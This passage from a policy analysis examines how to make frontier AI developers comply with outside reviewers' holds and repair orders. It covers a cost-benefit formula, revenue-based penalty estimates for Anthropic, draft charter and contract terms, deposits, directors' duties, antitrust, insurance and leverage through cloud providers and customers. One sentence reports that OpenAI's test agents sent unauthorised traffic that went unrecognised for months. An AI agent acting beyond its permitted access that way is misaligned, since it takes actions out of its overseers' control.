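A hold or a repair order protects people only if the developer carries it out. A developer that weighs nothing but cost will do so when obeying is cheaper than refusing. As a formula, it obeys when

*C* < (*p* × *F*) + *R* + *L*

*C* is the cost of obeying, which includes lost sales, engineering work and the anger of staff and investors. OpenAI's board gave in to such anger in November 2023. *F* is the legal penalty for refusing and *p* is the probability that the company pays it, so *p* × *F* is the expected penalty. *R* is the harm from a damaged reputation, such as wary customers or researchers who resign. *L* is what others would take away under a contract or a law, such as business, money on deposit, insurance or a licence.

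### Penalties and delays in Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day.

A two-week release delay could cost Anthropic $610 million, assuming it never recovered the lost sales. Its revenue had grown by 47% since the previous quarter, and the estimate assumes that it would grow by the same proportion again, adding $8 billion over the next quarter. It also assumes that a new model released on the first day would bring in half of that increase, or about $43 million a day.

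| Event | Cost | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Fine of 3% of a year's revenue, at the rate of the third quarter of 2025 | $168 million | 22 hours |
| Two-week delay, on the assumptions above | $610 million | 3.3 days |
| Loss of customers who supply 1% of revenue, for a year | $680 million | 3.7 days |
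| Fine of 3% of a year's revenue, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $2 billion | 11 days |

A $1 million penalty could not persuade Anthropic to accept such a delay, even if the company were certain to pay it. A $2 billion fine could, if the company thought its chance of paying was more than about 30%. But the EU AI Act calculates its 3% limit from turnover in the previous financial year, so its fines are weakest against the companies that are growing fastest. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and a fine based on a year at that rate would cost much less than the delay.

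Other losses can deter a developer when the expected fine is too small. If Anthropic faced a $2 billion fine and a 25% chance of paying it, the expected penalty would be about $510 million, and the company would still release the model. If customers who supplied 1% of its revenue also left for a year, defying the ruling would cost nearly $1.2 billion, and the company would delay the release.

These estimates count lost revenue, which overstates the cost of waiting because a company spends less on computing while it holds a model back. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, the lost sales would have produced only about $90 million in profit. The true loss is probably higher, because the company has already committed to much of the computing, and it would be higher still if customers switched to a competitor for good. But a much smaller threat would make a developer near the bottom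 of the range comply. Anthropic can also absorb a loss of this size. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

The formula leaves out conscience and legal duty. Delaware courts hold that directors may not knowingly break the law, even when doing so would be profitable, but generally treat a breach of contract as a business decision that the company can pay for. Directors therefore have more reason to obey an order backed by statute than a contractual one, even if the penalties are identical.

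### Draft terms for a charter or contract

Few developers have accepted terms that would raise the right-hand side of the formula. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety policies. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee responsible for AI risk. Microsoft scored highest for independent internal audit, at 50%. In April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concluded that no institution could compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. The European Commission gained that power in August, but the conclusion still largely holds elsewhere.

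A developer could accept such terms without waiting for a law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract that lets an outsider stop certain actions. The contract would be a middle step, after a company has published who holds which powers and before legislation makes the arrangement last. The table lists draft versions of the main terms, the weakness each one addresses, and the record of similar terms elsewhere.

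| Term | Draft | Weakness it answers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scope | The reviewer may examine any model the company trains, and an arbitrator settles disputes about scope. | The IFC's Board ruled a finding outside the CAO's remit | Tested in commercial arbitration |
| Named remedies | The reviewer may order a pause, a repair, a limited release, a withdrawal or compensation up to a stated limit. | ICANN's panels send decisions back to its board | Tested on posts at Meta, untried on AI models |
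| Deadlines | If the company misses a deadline, the reviewer's latest order stands. | Disputes outlast the models they concern | Tested in GAO protests |
| Interim hold | A credible warning of serious harm freezes the disputed action for three days, and only an appeal panel may extend the freeze. | Rulings arrive after the harm | Tested in GAO protests, untried on AI models |
| Deposit | A trustee holds $500 million of the company's money and pays any award the company has not paid within 30 days. | Winners cannot collect, as with FINRA's unpaid awards | Tested in coal mining, untried in AI |
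| Outside checking | An order remains open until an inspector the company did not choose confirms that the company has carried it out. | Meta marks its own work complete | Tested under the Bangladesh Accord |
| Right to sue | Anyone a ruling names, and the attorney general, may ask a court to enforce it. | The public cannot enforce Anthropic's trust agreement | Tested for ICANN's complainants; nobody has yet enforced OpenAI's promises to attorneys general |
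| Amendment and exit | For five years the company may not change or leave this agreement without the reviewer's consent, and it must finish every open case. | The power company at Mundra repaid its loan and left | Tested at ICANN and under the Bangladesh Accord |
| Outside leverage | If the company defies an order, its insurer, cloud provider and largest customers may suspend their contracts without penalty. | A reviewer cannot impose large losses alone | Insurers tested in nuclear power, customers under the Bangladesh Accord, cloud providers untried |

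### Scope, remedies and time

A company might fear giving a reviewer unlimited power, because a reviewer who could examine every model might treat any complaint about a chatbot as a safety case. One answer is to give the reviewer a broad right to inspect but let it stop only a short list of actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. They warn that a company could write the list so that it never applies, which is a good reason to negotiate the thresholds with outsiders and let an arbitrator interpret them.

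Engineers worry that an outsider will order a repair that breaks something else. The reviewer can avoid this by specifying the required result and letting the developer choose the method, as the Amsterdam court did with Grok. Compensation is limited so that stockholders and insurers can estimate how much the company has promised to pay.

A developer could delay a review until its deadline passes by handing over thousands of irrelevant documents, so the countdown should pause while the company withholds evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

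A deadline is also useless if nobody recognises the warning that should start it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that some of OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's test agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A contract should therefore make developers report incidents they cannot explain, as well as those they judge serious.

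On the assumptions used above, a three-day hold over a false warning would cost Anthropic about $130 million, less than a day's revenue. That is a lot to lose to one reviewer's mistake, but the company would know within three days whether a panel agreed with the reviewer. Smaller developers with a single product would suffer more, so the contract could set a higher standard of evidence for them.

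### Deposits

A deposit makes a penalty more likely to be effective, raising *p* in the formula, because the winner does not have to find and seize the developer's property. A $500 million deposit would tie up about 0.3% of the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that Anthropic had at the end of September. A start-up could not afford the same sum, so the amount should rise with revenue.

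A company may treat the deposit as the price of disobedience. If releasing a model early is worth $610 million, a developer that forfeits a $500 million deposit still gains $110 million. Deposits are therefore better suited to compensation than to holds, which need an injunction or the loss of something the developer cannot easily replace.

Federal law has placed a similar requirement on American coal companies since 1977. They must post a bond before they mine, and regulators can spend the money on restoring the land if the company does not. But some states accepted a large company's own promise in place of a bond, and several companies that had given such promises went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer's deposit should therefore be money held by someone else, not the developer's own promise to pay.

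### Secrets and capture

A reviewer with these powers would learn how a developer trains its models and where their safeguards fail, and a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. Financial auditors and security testers already handle valuable secrets, and Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing some of their methods. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for them. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove.

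Even with such access, an inspector who confirms that a developer has retrained a model will still be relying partly on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels technically out of reach for now and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain business from wider auditing, but admitting these limits does not help them sell audits.

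Reviewers may also become too friendly with the companies they review. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose asking who can fire the reviewer "and who pays the pension". They want developers to pay into a common fund that an independent body runs, so that no developer pays its own reviewer. Brundage and colleagues would make people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that limit because there are few frontier developers.

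A common fund does not remove the conflict of interest, since all the developers might prefer a lenient reviewer. A fixed levy would help, as would letting outsiders choose the fund's managers. Even an independent reviewer can be timid. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but had not used the strongest of them by the time the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop them. A rehearsal on a model that nobody urgently needs would test that power with little disruption.

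### Directors' duties

Directors might object that they cannot lawfully let an outsider overrule them. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives the management of a company to its board. In 2024 the state's Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that required the board of the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's consent before taking various actions. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 20 January 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case* (Stark, 2026) explains that the court held that any conflict between such terms and the board's authority would make them voidable, not void. A stockholder can challenge a void term at any time, but a challenge to a voidable term can come too late, as this one had.

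According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the court did not decide whether the terms were lawful, and how far a contract may restrain a board remains unsettled. Delaware's legislature had added a section to its company law that lets companies make such agreements with their stockholders. A review body that owned a share might be able to use that section.

The company's charter is a safer place for the term. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires the board to manage the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law itself or the charter, and lets the charter give the board's powers to other people. The board's duties transfer with those powers, so a reviewer who took over the decision to release a model might owe duties to the stockholders and need protection from their lawsuits.

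Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can more easily justify obeying an expensive ruling, because the company need not put profit first. But this legal form makes them directly accountable only to stockholders, as Anthropic acknowledges in its description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. The draft right to sue would give people outside the company their own claim.

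The draft lets people go to court only to enforce an existing ruling, so they could not ask a judge to decide again whether a model was dangerous. Developers may fear that competitors and campaigners would use this right to harass them, and this restriction limits that risk. If a ruling protected the public at large and named nobody, only the attorney general could go to court. A contract cannot force an attorney general to act, so people named in a ruling also need their own right to enforce it.

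### Changing the terms or leaving

After Anthropic's stock market listing, a simple-majority vote on charter amendments would do little to protect the reviewer's powers from repeal. The founders' Class F share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement. If the board proposed deleting those powers, the founders could approve the change alone. The review body could instead hold a special class of stock, as Anthropic's Trust does, and have a veto over amendments.

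The supermajority of stockholders needed to override the Trust's trustees grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A developer could similarly make a promise that is fairly easy to withdraw at first and becomes harder to withdraw as its models become more capable.

Companies have good reason to fear being locked into a bad reviewer. A five-year term would limit the damage, and an arbitrator could replace a biased or incompetent reviewer without releasing the company from its promise. The agreement would also have to cover mergers, moves to another state and transfers of a model to a subsidiary, or the company could use them to avoid its obligations without breaking the agreement.

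### Competition law

If several developers accepted delays imposed by the same reviewer, competition authorities might treat them as a cartel restricting supply. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Developers cannot easily avoid antitrust risk by acting alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as a promise to admit embedded evaluators, but not to slow the development of its most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too. Each developer could sign a separate contract, and the reviewer could judge each model on its own evidence without revealing release dates or prices to the other developers. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department for its opinion of a plan before they carry it out. Shared safety tests and a common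 fund would be much easier to defend than a shared release schedule. An industry-wide pause would probably need a statute.

### Insurers

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer, charge it more if it is careless and refuse to cover it if it ignores warnings. The insurer could also require the developer to obey an outside reviewer as a condition of the policy. But insurance also creates the moral hazard that worries development banks, because an insured company may take less care.

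Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that regulation by insurance helps most with catastrophes that harm people who are not the company's customers. Customers already punish faulty products, but a developer may underestimate the danger of a catastrophe or have too little money to pay for one. He proposes a law requiring only the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. If the law instead required many companies to carry about $100 million for all kinds of harm, insurers would give each company and risk little attention and exclude the worst risks wherever they could.

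Trout would also bar developers from using a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive would have little reason to discipline its owner. He expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover somewhere above $500 million. Developers could then form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or the government could make insurers share the risk. American Nuclear Insurers, a precedent from nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and bases its prices partly on what the inspectors find.

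Trout works for an AI insurance company, and not everyone agrees with him about which risks insurers can handle. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the operational risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Trout is one of the many contributors to their paper, but not every author endorsed every claim. The disagreement is about whether an insurer can price an event that has never happened. Trout thinks a specialist with a lot of money at stake would learn to model it. Even then, an insurer whose liability was capped at $2 billion would have no financial reason to care whether the damage reached $3 billion or $300 billion.

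Higher premiums alone would not worry a large developer. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6–10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about one day of Anthropic's revenue. If the law forbade developers to operate without cover, cancellation would be a far greater threat, because the policy would work like a licence. A private insurer should not have that much power unless the developer can appeal, so the clause should allow cancellation only after the developer has defied a final ruling.

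Legislators could make legal protection conditional in the same way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain a safe harbour from liability, which the private body could revoke if they broke its rules. A developer facing large claims would have a strong reason to comply. But people harmed while the certificate was valid could lose the chance of compensation, and private bodies might compete for developers by being lenient. The government would have to withdraw authorisation from lenient bodies, and a deposit could compensate people who had lost their right to sue.

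### Cloud providers and customers

A cloud provider could enforce a hold by refusing to run the model. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which shows how much it depends on suppliers. The suppliers also depend on Anthropic's money, and some invest in AI developers or compete with them. A provider might therefore ignore a ruling to protect its income, or use one to hurt a competitor. The contract could reduce both risks by requiring the provider to suspend only the model named in a published order, and only until the reviewer lifts the order.

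Cloud providers' leverage over developers may not last. Nolan reports that Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure to replace expensive short-term computing. A developer that ran a model entirely on its own machines could ignore a cloud provider's threat, though it would still need customers.

Large customers have some bargaining power, as the discounts Anthropic gave them suggest. A bank or hospital group could ask for the right to suspend payments if the developer defied its reviewer. Few customers would want to stop using a model their business depends on, so the contract should also let them withhold new orders while they arrange a replacement. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. Governments could also require developers to obey the auditor's final rulings. But some frontier developers sell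 little or nothing to governments, and an official who badly wants a new model may be the customer least willing to enforce the requirement.
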